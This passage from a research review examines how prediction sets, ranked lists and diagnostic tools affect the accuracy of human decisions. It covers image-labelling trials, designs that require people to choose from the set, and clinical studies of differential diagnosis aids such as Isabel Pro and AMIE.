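Cresswell and colleagues gave their two kinds of set the same coverage, but in this trial coverage differed widely on the photographs where sets did best. For the 20 hard corrupted photographs, the sets contained the correct label 18 times, the ten-label lists eight times and the single labels once. On the easy photographs, where all the displays contained the answer, sets had no advantage. The simplest explanation is that people did better with sets on the hard corrupted photographs because the answer was more often on the screen. A fixed list of 60 labels might have worked as well, but the trial didn't test one.

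The choice of photographs also made this difference in coverage larger than usual. Across all the test photographs with these five corruptions, conformal sets contained the correct label about 80% of the time and ten-label lists about 70%. For the 40 corrupted photographs in the trial, the figures were 95% and 70%. Zhang and colleagues report that this happened when they balanced the groups by difficulty and set size; they didn't select for coverage.

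Hullman writes that the team would ideally have included cases where the stated guarantee was false. But making the sets fail as badly as the top label did would have required a lot of cherry-picking, because their coverage held up fairly well under every corruption the team tried. She thinks the results are most informative when a designer expects sets to handle unfamiliar data better than other displays would, and she doubts that designers would have a good sense of this. Even within this trial's material, sets built for 95% coverage achieved only 72% over all the glass-blurred photographs.

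Zhang and colleagues write on their lab's website that prediction sets "excel" at helping people label out-of-distribution images. In the published paper, they claim only "some advantage" in the setting they studied, which fits the evidence better.

Results could also differ with newer models. The model in the trial was trained only on ImageNet, where heavy blur and frost are rare. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that later models are trained on much larger collections of web images that already include such pictures, so these corruptions are no longer out-of-distribution for them. They devised six stranger distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures, and tested 19 people in a laboratory. The best models generally matched or beat the best human observers. A current model would probably produce much shorter sets for the blurred photographs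 in Zhang and colleagues' trial, so sets of 90 labels would be less common and sets would have less room to outperform a single suggestion. Photographs that are unfamiliar in some other way could still lead to long sets.

### The burden of a long list

A set that contains the correct label doesn't help if the reader fails to find it. On unaltered photographs, the set contained the correct label for 60% of the wrong answers in the conformal arm and 80% of those in the ten-label arm. The ten-label lists contained the answer for 39 of the 40 unaltered photographs, so a wrong answer in that arm usually meant passing over a correct label. The higher figure therefore doesn't mean that ten labels are harder to read.

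For hard corrupted photographs, the smaller sets contained the correct label 90% of the time, but people gave it only 45% of the time. Even if every correct answer came from the list, people overlooked or rejected the correct label about half the time when it was listed. With heavy blur, some may have read the right label without being able to tell it was right.

*Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (Ding, Fermanian and Salmon, 2025) simulates two extreme kinds of reader. One always finds the correct label if the set contains it, and the other picks a label from the set at random. With sets of about 30 labels and 90% coverage, the first would be right 90% of the time and the second roughly 3%. Zhang and colleagues' participants were about halfway between the two, although they could also use the ranking and search outside the set. Ding and colleagues note that accuracy doesn't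 measure the effort of working through a longer list, which even the perfect reader has to do. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, people with ten labels or a conformal set took slightly longer over the 16 photographs than people with one label or none.

Covering rare categories reliably can also require long lists. Ding and colleagues built conformal sets for photographs of 1,081 plant species, aiming to include the correct name 90% of the time. The standard method's sets averaged 1.57 labels, but for 421 species they contained the correct name no more than half the time. Setting a separate threshold for each species raised every species above 50%, but it also raised the average to 780 labels, too many for a person to read. Many species had too few calibration photographs to set a useful threshold.

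Their compromise divides the model's score for each species by how common it is, which makes rare plants more likely to enter the set. The average set grew only to 2.57 labels, and the number of poorly covered species fell to 180. The sets in Zhang and colleagues' trial grew long because of the model's uncertainty about corrupted photographs, so this adjustment might not have shortened them. Ding and colleagues tested the adjustment on simulated readers rather than people.

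### How far off the wrong answers were

Calling a minivan a truck is a smaller mistake than calling it a teapot, so Zhang and colleagues also counted the steps between the chosen label and the correct one in the category tree. A correct answer scored zero, and the worst answer in the trial was 27 steps away.

This measure mostly followed accuracy, because every correct answer counts as zero. The two differed for the hard unaltered photographs with smaller sets. People with one label were about as accurate on these as people without help, but their answers were closer to the truth, averaging 1.8 steps away rather than 2.4. A wrong suggestion can apparently still lead someone to the right part of the tree. With conformal sets the average was 1.5.

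On hard corrupted photographs, people with sets gave answers that averaged 4.2 steps away when the sets were smaller and 3.4 when they were larger. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the longer lists may have given people more clues, though they call the effect small. But the unaided control group improved more, from an average of 5.7 steps on the photographs with smaller sets to somewhere between 3.0 and 3.7 on those with larger sets. The more likely explanation is that the second group of photographs was easier for people to recognise.

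### What people would pay

After the last photograph, participants stated how much they would pay, from $0 to $8, to keep the same display for another 16 photographs. The average offer was $1.84 for ten labels, $1.78 for conformal sets and $1.70 for one label. These differences are negligible given how much individual offers varied. People in the small study by Babbar and colleagues rated sets as more useful than a single label, but participants here offered an average of only eight cents more for conformal sets than for one label.

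These offers were roughly twice what the help added to people's earnings. Compared with the control group, people made about $0.98 more in bonuses with sets, $0.88 more with ten labels and $0.86 more with one. The gap between offers and extra earnings was smallest for sets, at $0.80, and largest for ten labels, at $0.96, but the intervals overlap heavily. Zhang and colleagues see weak evidence that people undervalue sets relative to the other displays.

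I would be wary of reading even that much into it.

The question was hypothetical, so a generous answer cost participants nothing, and none of them had worked both with and without a display. They may also have valued not having to search through 1,000 labels, which the bonus doesn't reflect.

### Staying within the list

About 39% of participants given conformal sets said they looked at the suggestions first and then checked them against their own judgment, compared with 32% of those given ten labels and 17% of those given one. Around a fifth in each arm said they formed their own idea first, and hardly anyone reported ignoring the suggestions altogether.

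The answers themselves show how much the list mattered. This table gives the share of people who took every one of their answers from the display:

| Photographs | One label | Ten labels | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered (4 per person) | 39% | 95% | 90% |
| Corrupted (12 per person) | 3% | 25% | 48% |

These figures, like adoption rates, can overstate the influence of a long list, but people shown several suggestions also reported searching less. About 60% of those shown one label said they used the category tree to find a better match, compared with 23% of those shown ten labels and 28% of those shown sets.

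In this trial, it was sensible for people with conformal sets to choose only from the labels they were shown, because the sets omitted the correct label for only two of the 40 corrupted photographs. The ten-label lists omitted it for 12, so anyone who chose only from those lists would get those photographs wrong.

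## Requiring people to choose from the set

In the trials by Cresswell and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues, people could answer outside the set, so they had to judge when to overrule it. A designer can remove that decision by accepting only answers from the set. Automatic systems in some aircraft already restrict pilots in a similar way, by blocking certain actions. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) compared requiring people to choose from the set with letting them answer outside it.

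### Strict and lenient versions

The researchers recruited 2,751 people through Prolific, paid them £9 an hour and collected 194,407 answers. Each question showed one of 1,200 noisy photographs and asked which of 16 categories it belonged to, such as "oven", "bear" or "truck". The researchers chose a noise level at which people sometimes fail but don't have to guess. The participants were ordinary online workers, though the researchers call them "experts".

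For each photograph, the researchers worked out every set that the conformal method could produce. The method adds labels in the order of the model's scores, so the possible sets are the top label alone, the top two, and so on up to all 16. This gave 19,200 pairs of a photograph and a set, with about ten answers per pair.

In the strict version, people could choose only from the labels in the set. In the lenient version, the instructions encouraged them to choose from the set, but an "Other" option let them pick any remaining label.

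People who chose from all 16 labels were right 76.0% of the time, and the model's top label was right for 84.8% of the photographs. The strict version beat the lenient one at every error rate α in the competitive range. The researchers plot the strict version's best accuracy on a chart but don't state the number. In a later paper, Straitouri and colleagues cite the trial to support the claim that restricted sets can make people more accurate than both the model and unaided people.

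### Why freedom lowered accuracy

A lenient system lets people choose the correct label when the set omits it, but it also lets them choose a wrong label from outside a set that contains the correct one. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez found that people using the lenient version consistently gave more wrong answers when the set contained the correct label than right answers when it did not. They attribute the lenient version's lower accuracy to this difference.

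That comparison should count only the extra mistakes people make when they may answer outside the set, because people with strict sets also choose wrongly from sets that contain the answer. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 sets contain the correct label. Lenient users get 90 of those wrong and answer 40 of the other 100 correctly, so they give 850 right answers. If strict users get 60 of the 900 wrong, they give 840 right answers. Lenient users are more accurate, even though 90 is more than 40, because they make only 30 more mistakes than strict users on the sets that contain the answer.

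In the trial, people were more accurate when they had to choose from the set. If both groups were equally able, the option to answer outside the set must have caused more mistakes than it prevented. The two versions had separate consent forms, and the paper doesn't mention random assignment between them. A large difference in ability seems unlikely with so many people from one platform, but this is weaker evidence than a randomized comparison.

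The result may also depend on what people can learn about the model. In the follow-up by Cresswell and colleagues with a weaker model, people who could answer freely were right more often than the sets contained the correct answer. Requiring them to choose from the sets would have capped their accuracy at the sets' coverage, about 80%. These participants saw the correct answer after every attempt, so they could learn when to distrust the model.

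People in the strict and lenient trial saw a mixture of sets from many possible systems, each with a different error rate α. The researchers later calculated the accuracy for each α from the answers people had given to the sets it would have produced. This let them evaluate every α with one experiment, but lenient users could not learn how often any one system leaves out the correct answer, which they would need to know to use "Other" well.

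### The best length for a set

Under the strict rule, a person can be right only if the set contains the correct label. Overall accuracy is therefore the coverage multiplied by how often people pick the correct label when it is there. Shorter sets lower the coverage but make the choice easier, as these invented numbers illustrate:

| Typical set | Coverage | Right when the set contains the answer | Overall accuracy |
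|---|---|---|---|
| 1 label | 85% | 100% | 85% |
| 2 labels | 95% | 95% | 90% |
| 5 labels | 99% | 88% | 87% |
| All 16 labels | 100% | 76% | 76% |

Cutting the set from five labels to two lowers coverage by four points, but people choose so much better from two labels that overall accuracy rises by three points. Cutting it from two labels to one leaves people nothing to choose between, but it lowers coverage by ten points, and accuracy falls. A designer can't find the best α from the model's scores alone, because the best α depends on how well people choose from sets of each length.

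In the trial, accuracy returned to the level of unaided people when α was close to 0 or 1. Every set contained all 16 labels when α was close to 0, and most sets were empty when it was close to 1. When a set was empty, the researchers let people choose from the full list.

The trial's 120 calibration photographs allow only 120 possible thresholds, but testing each one separately would take many participants. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez need fewer because they use each answer to evaluate several thresholds. Suppose the model ranks the correct label third, and a person who sees the top six labels chooses it. The researchers infer that this person would also have been right with the top three, four or five labels. With only one or two, the person would have been wrong because the correct label would have been missing. If the person instead chooses wrongly from six labels, the researchers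 infer a wrong answer for every longer set.

These inferences assume counterfactual monotonicity, meaning that a person who picks the correct label from a longer set would also have picked it from any shorter set that still contained it. The search tests the middle unresolved threshold each time, so it can cover all 120 thresholds with about seven answers instead of 120. The researchers also prove a bound on the search's regret, which is the expected number of correct answers lost because the best threshold is still unknown. After t answers, the regret is at most on the order of √(t · log m · log T), where m is the number of thresholds and T is the planned number of answers. The bound for a standard search has m in place of log m.

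In replays of the trial's data, this method lost fewer correct answers than standard searches. It also found better thresholds than the group's earlier method, which assumed a particular formula for how people choose.

No experiment can verify the assumption directly, because a person can see a photograph for the first time only once. The researchers tested what happens when the assumption fails. For every photograph, they shuffled the right and wrong answers among the sets that contained the correct label, which removed any link between set size and accuracy. One version of the search still found a threshold with accuracy only 3.8% below the best available.

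### Testing set size on the same photograph

The model produces longer sets for harder photographs, so accuracy would fall as sets grew even if nobody looked at them, as it did in the control arm of the trial by Cresswell and colleagues. Ordinary use of a model therefore can't show whether long sets make people less accurate. In the trial by Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, different people saw the same photograph with two labels, six labels or all 16, so the photograph's difficulty can't explain differences in their accuracy.

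Ten answers per pair were too few to measure the effect for each photograph separately, so the researchers sorted the photographs into five equal groups by how often people had labeled them correctly. Within each group, they compared sets of different sizes, using only sets that contained the correct label. People were more accurate with smaller sets in the three harder groups and almost always right at every set size in the two easier ones.

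Grouping the photographs makes the comparison less exact than testing each one separately. A photograph whose correct label the model ranked fifth enters the comparison only at set sizes of five and above, so the small sets cover a narrower range of photographs. This probably doesn't explain the result. The researchers' measure of difficulty counts trials where people were certain to fail because a strict set omitted the correct label. A photograph with many such failures can fall in the same difficulty group as one with none only if people did better on it when the label was available. Including these photographs would raise accuracy for the larger sets and partly hide the advantage of smaller ones.

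The researchers then split the participants into a more accurate and a less accurate half, and smaller sets helped both. They don't report which half gained more over working alone, so we can't tell from the trial whether sets narrow or widen the gap between strong and weak participants. The split is rough because it uses the same answers as the comparison, so someone who happened to get many strict sets without the correct label would count as less skilled. Straitouri and colleagues later repeated the check separately for each correct label and found the same pattern wherever the task was not too easy.

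This evidence bears on whether conformal sets help because they are short or because their length signals which cases are hard, a question the trial by Cresswell and colleagues left open. Every photograph here appeared with sets of every size, so length did not indicate difficulty across the trial, yet shorter sets still helped. Removing wrong options is therefore enough to raise accuracy, at least under a strict rule. Part of the gain comes from better odds of guessing correctly. If the correct label is in the set, a person who guesses has a one-in-two chance with two labels, compared with one in sixteen with the full list, and is certain to be right when it is the only label they can choose.

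### When the set turns a right answer into a wrong one

A strict system can raise average accuracy and still cause some people to get cases wrong that they would have gotten right alone, because the set may omit the label they would have chosen. Straitouri and colleagues call this counterfactual harm. For one person and one case, they define it as max(0, a − b), where a is 1 if the person would be right alone and 0 otherwise, and b is 1 if the person would be right with the set and 0 otherwise. Its average over all cases is the share of cases in which the system turns a right answer into a wrong one.

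Nobody can observe how a person would answer the same question both alone and with a set, but assuming counterfactual monotonicity makes this unnecessary. Working alone means choosing from the full list, and the assumption implies that anyone who succeeds alone would also succeed with a shorter set that contains the correct label. Harm then occurs exactly when the person is right alone and the set omits that label. A designer can estimate how often this happens before anyone uses the system, from people's unaided answers and the sets the system would have shown them.

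In the two-label row of the invented table above, people working alone label 760 of 1,000 photographs correctly. The sets omit the correct label for 50 photographs. If people would have labeled 30 of those correctly on their own, the harm is 3% (30 of 1,000). With the sets, people label 900 photographs correctly, so the system also turns 170 wrong answers into right ones (760 − 30 + 170 = 900).

Straitouri and colleagues warn against relying on an untestable assumption when the stakes are high. They also use a weaker assumption that experiments can check: people are on average at least as accurate with a shorter set that contains the correct label. The weaker assumption gives only a range for the harm. The lower end is the same 3%. The upper end adds every case in which the person was wrong alone and the set contained the correct label. The example has 220 such cases, so the upper end is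 25%. The researchers acknowledge that the range is often wide.

To keep harm below a chosen limit, they adapt conformal risk control, which extends the conformal method from missed labels to other kinds of error. They use n calibration cases with known correct labels and people's unaided answers. For each threshold, they count the number of cases, k, in which the person was right but the set would have omitted the correct label. They allow the threshold only if (k + 1)/(n + 1) is no higher than the limit.

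With a limit of 1%, k can be at most 9 for 1,000 calibration cases and must be 0 for 120. A small sample therefore rules out many systems that would have stayed within the limit. If counterfactual monotonicity holds, the method guarantees that the limit is met on average over new cases and calibration samples, much as ordinary conformal prediction guarantees coverage.

The researchers tested the method on 32,431 unaided answers from 145 people and on the answers from the 2,751-person trial. For the unaided answers, they used five models and simulated how people would choose from the sets. Every system that shortened the list caused some harm, and the most accurate systems exceeded a 1% limit on harm.

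The researchers plot the resulting loss of accuracy but don't give a number for it, and it may be small. They note in an appendix that the most accurate systems had harm close to 1%, so those systems can't have exceeded the limit by much. On less noisy photographs, they found almost no conflict between accuracy and harm. Their measure treats all wrong answers as equally bad, and they caution that a limit on average harm could still leave some demographic groups worse off than others.

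People can also lose correct answers when they are free to ignore the set. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Round Human–AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, asked 50 Prolific participants to count shapes in cluttered pictures, over 1,000 trials in total. Each person saw a picture for one second and proposed a range of three numbers. The person then saw the AI's set, looked at the picture again for half a second and revised the range. The AI then gave a second set, and the person gave a final range of three numbers.

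In one version of the system, people whose first range contained the right number dropped that number in 5.1% of trials when the AI's sets kept it, and in 35.3% when the AI left it out. The sets could also help people who had first missed the right number. In another version, these people found it in 35.8% of trials when the AI's final set contained it, and in 6.4% when it did not.

Some of these differences may come from the pictures, because the AI probably leaves out the right number more often on hard pictures, and people may waver on those anyway. Comparing the versions avoids this problem because Noorani and colleagues assigned participants to them at random. Two of the versions had different targets for how often the AI would leave out a right number that the person had included. The target was 30% of all trials in one version and 5% in the other. People abandoned correct ranges more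 often with the 30% version. But the study had only 50 people across three versions, and no group worked without AI.

### Sets built around people's mistakes

When people must choose from the set, their accuracy can't exceed its coverage, but high coverage helps little if they then pick the wrong label. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets*, De Toni, Okati and colleagues (2024) look for the set from which people are most likely to choose correctly, instead of aiming for coverage.

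Their example has three labels, here called A, B and C, with probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%. When the correct label is A, people can't tell the three apart and choose each a third of the time. When it is B or C, they choose A 40% of the time but never confuse B with C. A conformal set adds labels from the most to the least probable, so it can't contain B and C without A.

| Set | Coverage | People right |
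|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 40% |
| A, B | 75% | 41% |
| A, B, C | 100% | 49% |
| B, C | 60% | 60% |

With the full list, people's accuracy is 0.40 × 1/3 + 0.35 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.6, or about 0.49. Without A, people recognise every B and every C, so their accuracy is 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60. The best set leaves out A, the most probable label, because including it leads people to get some Bs and Cs wrong.

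Leaving A out of the set also guarantees a wrong answer whenever A is correct, including in the one-third of those cases that people would have got right on their own. These make up 13% of all cases and count as counterfactual harm under the definition above. A doctor might reasonably object to a system that hides the most likely diagnosis because doctors choose it too often.

Finding the best set is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in general. De Toni and colleagues prove that no fast method can guarantee even a good approximation unless P = NP. Their own method starts from an empty set and keeps adding whichever label most improves people's estimated accuracy. It does this first with only the model's top label as a candidate, then with the top two, the top three and so on, and keeps the best set found at any step. It estimates accuracy from the model's probabilities and a table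 of how often people confuse each pair of labels.

They tested the method on the same 1,200 photographs at four noise levels, but only with a simulated person whose mistakes followed the pattern of those real people made without help.

| Noise level | Model alone | Simulated person alone | With best conformal sets | With sets built around mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 95.7% | 95.7% |
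| 95 | 89.5% | 85.9% | 94.6% | 95.1% |
| 110 | 85.7% | 77.1% | 91.9% | 92.5% |
| 125 | 79.2% | 60.3% | 86.0% | 87.4% |

Almost all the improvement over the unaided person came from conformal sets. The new method added at most 1.4 percentage points, and at level 110, the one used in the strict and lenient trial, it added 0.6, no more than the typical variation between runs. The researchers gave conformal sets an advantage by using the error rate that turned out best on the test photographs. They also gave the new method an advantage by supplying it with the exact formula the simulated person used to choose, which real people would not follow perfectly.

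The advantage was larger on artificial tasks with ten labels. With a model that was right 70% of the time, the weakest simulated person reached 78.2% accuracy with the new sets and 73.4% with the best conformal ones. In one of these tasks, the new sets were larger overall, but they were two to three times less likely to contain both the correct label and the label the simulated person most often mistook for it.

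### Narrowing a series of decisions

The answer for one photograph doesn't affect the next photograph. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, applied the strict rule to a game in which every choice changes the situation. They recruited 1,600 people through Prolific, and each played ten games.

The game shows a forest of 100 tiles, some of them on fire. At each step the player puts out one burning tile, and the fire then spreads at random to some of the healthy tiles next to those still burning. The player tries to keep as many tiles as possible from catching fire. An AI agent trained on the game rates how useful it would be to put out each burning tile. The system scales these ratings from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and the player may choose only tiles within a set margin of the best one. The player is effectively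 unaided at a margin of 1, which allows every burning tile, and has almost no choice at a margin of 0.

Players did best with a margin of around 0.1. On average, they scored 29.65% better than unaided players and 2.31% better than the agent playing alone. The score subtracts a point for each tile that catches fire, with slightly less weight on later losses, so scoring 29.65% better means losing roughly 30% fewer tiles. The agent was far better than unaided players, but players with a narrowed choice slightly outscored it, so they must have improved on its preferred move often enough to outweigh their mistakes.

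The gain over unaided players is large and well supported. The lead over the agent is less certain, because the researchers picked the best margin from the same games in which they measured the lead, which tends to exaggerate a small difference. Still, players beat the agent with several different margins, and a t-test gave p = 0.01. The lead might be smaller with a stronger agent.

The study shows that narrowing players' choice of tiles helps. It does not show whether players would have done as well if they could see the agent's preferred tiles and still choose others, because no version of the game allowed this.

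## Doctors given lists of possible diagnoses

Doctors have used computer-made lists of possible diagnoses since the 1970s. A differential diagnosis is a list of the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. Programs called differential diagnosis generators produce one by matching the patient's details and symptoms against a large database of diseases.

One argument for both these programs and prediction sets is that a list can bring up an answer the person would not have thought of. Marcin, Hautz and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of a computerised diagnostic decision support tool on diagnostic quality*, cite research in which misdiagnosis was most common when doctors had never considered the correct condition. Those doctors tried to explain away evidence that did not fit the diagnoses they had considered.

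The lists usually come without a coverage guarantee, so researchers can only count afterwards how often the lists contained the right diagnosis. Riches, Panagioti and colleagues (2016) pooled earlier tests in *The Effectiveness of Electronic Differential Diagnoses (DDX) Generators*. According to Marcin and colleagues, the lists contained the correct diagnosis in 70% of cases overall, and in 89% for a commercial program called Isabel Pro. Most of those tests ran the programs on past cases, so the 89% rate is not guaranteed to hold for new patients.

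None of the clinical studies described here used conformal sets, so they can show whether several candidates help a trained person, but not whether varying the list's length with the model's uncertainty matters.

### A trial in four emergency departments

The most realistic test took place in four Swiss emergency departments between June 2022 and June 2023. In *Diagnoses supported by a computerised diagnostic decision support system versus conventional diagnoses*, Hautz, Marcin and colleagues (2025) compared Isabel Pro with usual care in a trial called DDX-BRO. They randomized whole departments because the software needs installation and staff training. Each department followed one of two schedules, with six periods that alternated between Isabel Pro and usual care.

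The trial enrolled adults with abdominal pain, fever of unknown origin, fainting, or vague complaints such as weakness. Many diseases can cause these symptoms, and doctors have no agreed routine for investigating them, so a list should have had a good chance of helping. The researchers excluded patients in immediate danger and those who arrived with a diagnosis from another doctor. They analysed 1,204 patients, 559 from periods with the program and 645 from periods without it.

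In the periods with the program, a resident (a doctor still in specialist training) took the history, examined the patient and typed in the signs that seemed relevant. The program returned its list before the resident ordered further tests. The trial used this timing because an earlier experiment with written cases had found that doctors and students made better lists when they consulted the program early. Nurses reminded the residents to use the program, and the residents used it for all but 40 of the 559 patients.

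Hautz and colleagues could not check emergency patients' diagnoses against a known correct answer, as one can with labeled photographs, so they recorded whether any of four things happened within 14 days: the patient died, needed unplanned medical care, went from a ward to intensive care within the first 24 hours, or received a different diagnosis. The staff who assessed these outcomes did not know which patients' doctors had used the program.

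At least one of the four happened to 18% of patients in each arm. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.96, with a 95% interval from 0.71 to 1.30. An odds ratio divides the odds of an event in one group (the probability that it happens over the probability that it doesn't) by the odds in another, so 1 means no difference. Given the control arm's rate of 18%, the interval corresponds to a rate of about 14% to 23% in the intervention arm. The trial therefore rules out a large benefit, but not a modest benefit or modest harm.

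| Within 14 days | Usual care | With the list | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the four events | 18% | 18% | 0.96 (0.71 to 1.30) |
| Different diagnosis | 9% | 7% | 0.73 (0.47 to 1.13) |
| Unplanned medical care | 11% | 12% | 1.21 (0.84 to 1.74) |

The row on changed diagnoses comes closest to measuring accuracy. It favours the list, but the difference is well within the range of chance. Within seven days, 10% of patients in the list periods had sought unplanned care, compared with 7% in the control periods (p = 0.03). However, this was the only one of 15 secondary comparisons with a p-value below 0.05, and chance alone would produce about one.

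### Why the list may have made no difference

The outcome measure reflected diagnostic error only imprecisely, because patients return to hospital for many reasons that a better diagnosis would not have changed. Two senior emergency doctors reviewed the full records of 100 patients and found a missed chance to diagnose correctly in 54% of those with one of the four events and in 4% of those without. On these figures, missed chances account for roughly 10 of the 18 percentage points. Hautz and colleagues had sized the trial to detect a fall of five points, so the program would have had to prevent about half of those misses to show a clear effect.

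Residents in both arms also discussed every patient with a senior doctor before discharge. Two doctors together diagnose more accurately than one, and the senior doctor may already have suggested the alternatives that the list would have added. Hautz and colleagues suggest testing such programs where doctors work alone.

They also argue that a list can correct only errors of reasoning. In studies with written cases, those are the only errors possible, because the doctor has all the relevant facts on one page. In an emergency department, facts arrive one at a time, the doctor has several patients at once, and colleagues keep interrupting. If nobody asks about a recent journey, a program that works from the doctor's notes can't supply that fact.

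The lists may simply have had little effect on what doctors wrote. Doctors recorded a single discharge diagnosis, with no alternatives, for 78% of control patients and 79% of patients whose doctors had the program. Doctors with the program may have considered more conditions early on and then ruled them out with tests, but the two arms ordered scans and blood tests at similar rates. Hautz and colleagues logged every list and plan to report separately how often the lists included the diagnosis that patients had at 14 days. Until then, it is unclear whether the lists lacked the right diagnosis or the doctors passed over it.

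### A language model's list compared with a search engine

A list did help with written cases, which have known answers. In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (2025), McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues at Google tested AMIE, a language model the company had trained further on medical material. They took 302 cases from a *New England Journal of Medicine* series that presents difficult patients as puzzles, and gave them to 20 American specialists in internal medicine with a median of nine years' experience.

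Two doctors with similar experience read each case. Both first wrote a list of three to ten diagnoses without help. One of them, chosen at random, then revised their list using search engines and medical reference works. The other had the same tools plus AMIE, but rarely used anything except AMIE. The trial thus compared AMIE with ordinary research, which is a harder standard than no help. Both doctors got a second look at the case, so extra time to think doesn't inflate the difference between them.

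AMIE gave doctors explanations as well as a list. Doctors could use a suggested opening question to request the ten most likely diagnoses and the reasons for them, and could then ask more. They asked an average of about three questions per case. Any gain may therefore come partly from the explanations.

Another specialist, who had the full published case but was not told who had written each list, judged whether the list included the final diagnosis and at what position.

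| List written by | Final diagnosis ranked first | Final diagnosis anywhere on the list | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors without help | 15.9% | 33.6% | 6.4 |
| Doctors with search | 24.3% | 44.5% | 6.9 |
| Doctors with AMIE | 25.2% | 51.8% | 7.6 |
| AMIE alone | 29.2% | 59.1% | 10 |

Doctors with AMIE had the final diagnosis on their lists seven percentage points more often than doctors with search (p = 0.03). This probably understates the effect, because the AMIE group happened to start from worse lists. With AMIE, doctors added the final diagnosis to their lists in 73 cases and removed it in 11, a net gain of about 21 points. With search, they added it in 37 and removed it in 12, a net gain of about eight points.

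AMIE led doctors to list the right diagnosis more often than search did, but it barely increased how often they ranked that diagnosis first. On that measure, the two groups differed by less than one percentage point, or about three cases out of 302.

On both measures, AMIE alone did better than doctors who used it, so the combination did not achieve human-AI synergy. In interviews, the doctors said they tended to keep their first list and that their follow-up questions sometimes misdirected the model. They also said it would have helped to know when the model's answers were uncertain, but AMIE's fixed list of ten couldn't show this.

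The doctors also switched between the two kinds of help from case to case. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, show that randomizing each decision separately can give biased estimates when people's behaviour changes as they use an algorithm. They analyse tools that recommend a single action, but the same problem could arise with lists of diagnoses. A doctor who learns from AMIE to consider a rare infection may remember it in a later case with search only, which would shrink the measured gap between the two. The Swiss trial has a milder form of the problem, since the same departments gained and lost the program with no break between periods. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic help, 149 of them medical. Only 51 of the 274 addressed such changes in behaviour.

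The journal's cases are rare, and their write-ups already organize the relevant facts clearly. Nobody has done that for a patient who has just arrived at the hospital. McDuff and colleagues caution against applying the result to everyday cases. AMIE was also built on PaLM 2, which Google has long since replaced. A current model's list would probably contain the right answer more often, but that alone wouldn't help doctors pick it out.

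### The right diagnosis somewhere on the list

In the experiments with photographs, a participant had to give one answer. A doctor who may list ten diagnoses gets credit if the right one is anywhere on the list, which is a much easier test. Suppose a doctor gives five diseases probabilities of 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10%, and these estimates are accurate. With the same knowledge, the doctor would be right 30% of the time by giving one answer, 75% of the time by listing three, and 100% of the time by listing all five.

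Doctors with AMIE wrote slightly longer lists, but this probably explains only a little of the AMIE result. When McDuff and colleagues cut AMIE's own lists to the length of the doctors' lists, its accuracy stayed at about 59%, so the correct diagnosis was seldom among the last few listed.

More importantly, a doctor can add a suggestion to a list without committing to it. The difference between listing a suggestion and committing to it can be large, as a study of skin disease shows. Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, recruited doctors from 39 countries and analysed the answers of 296 dermatologists and 350 primary-care doctors to ten photographs each. The tool suggested one disease, so the study does not directly test sets of suggestions, but the doctors themselves wrote lists. They typed up to three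 diagnoses, saw the suggestion, and could then put it first, add it as a further entry or ignore it.

The table gives their accuracy on the eight main diseases, with a version of the tool whose suggestion was right 47% of the time:

| | First diagnosis right, before and after | Right diagnosis on the list, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists | 27%, 36% | 37%, 60% |
| Primary-care doctors | 13%, 22% | 17%, 47% |

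Both groups gained nine points when judged by their first diagnosis, and 23 and 30 points when judged by their lists. The list gains fall by only one point if the tool's suggestion replaces the doctor's third diagnosis instead of being added, so the extra entry doesn't explain them. But a doctor who added every suggestion without looking at the photograph would have a list that was right at least as often as the tool, and would appear to have improved greatly.

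Groh and colleagues randomly reversed the order of the buttons for some doctors. When the button for putting a suggestion first was at the bottom of the screen, doctors accepted suggestions about as often, but they put fewer of them first and merely added more to the list. Dermatologists' first diagnoses were right 12 percentage points less often, and primary-care doctors' seven points less often.

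A longer list still has some value, because doctors test for the conditions they have in mind, but each wrong entry can lead to a needless test. In this study, the number of wrong diagnoses per case rose only slightly, from 1.40 to 1.58 for dermatologists and from 1.55 to 1.72 for primary-care doctors. The first diagnosis is a fairer measure of whether sets make people more accurate, and on that measure AMIE's list was no better than a search engine.

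### When the doctor must choose one diagnosis

An older study comes closer to the experiments with photographs, because it asked for a single answer and displayed several candidates. Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020), in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, had 302 people from 41 countries diagnose pictures of pigmented skin lesions, choosing among seven diagnoses. More than half were dermatologists, and most of the others were dermatology residents or general practitioners. They answered first without help and then with one of four displays:

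- the model's probability for each of the seven diagnoses;
- a single probability that the lesion was malignant;
- similar pictures with known diagnoses;
- the share of earlier human raters who had chosen each diagnosis.

Accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0% when people saw the seven probabilities. The earlier raters' votes also helped, but the malignancy figure and the similar pictures did not. Everyone answered alone first, so some of the improvement could in principle have come from looking twice. This is unlikely, because people also looked twice with the two displays that didn't help.

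This is good evidence that showing doctors a probability for each of seven diagnoses helps them choose among the seven. It is weaker evidence that several candidates help more than one does, because no display named only the most likely diagnosis. The malignancy figure was bound to do badly at this task, since it can't distinguish one benign lesion from another.

People seem to have been influenced mainly by the diagnosis the model rated most probable. When they changed their minds, they nearly always switched to that diagnosis, and they were more likely to switch when its probability was much higher than that of their own. When they kept a diagnosis that the model had not ranked first, the model had usually ranked it second or third. The lower-ranked diagnoses seem mainly to have made people feel they could keep their own answer, and a prediction set without probabilities would still do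 that.

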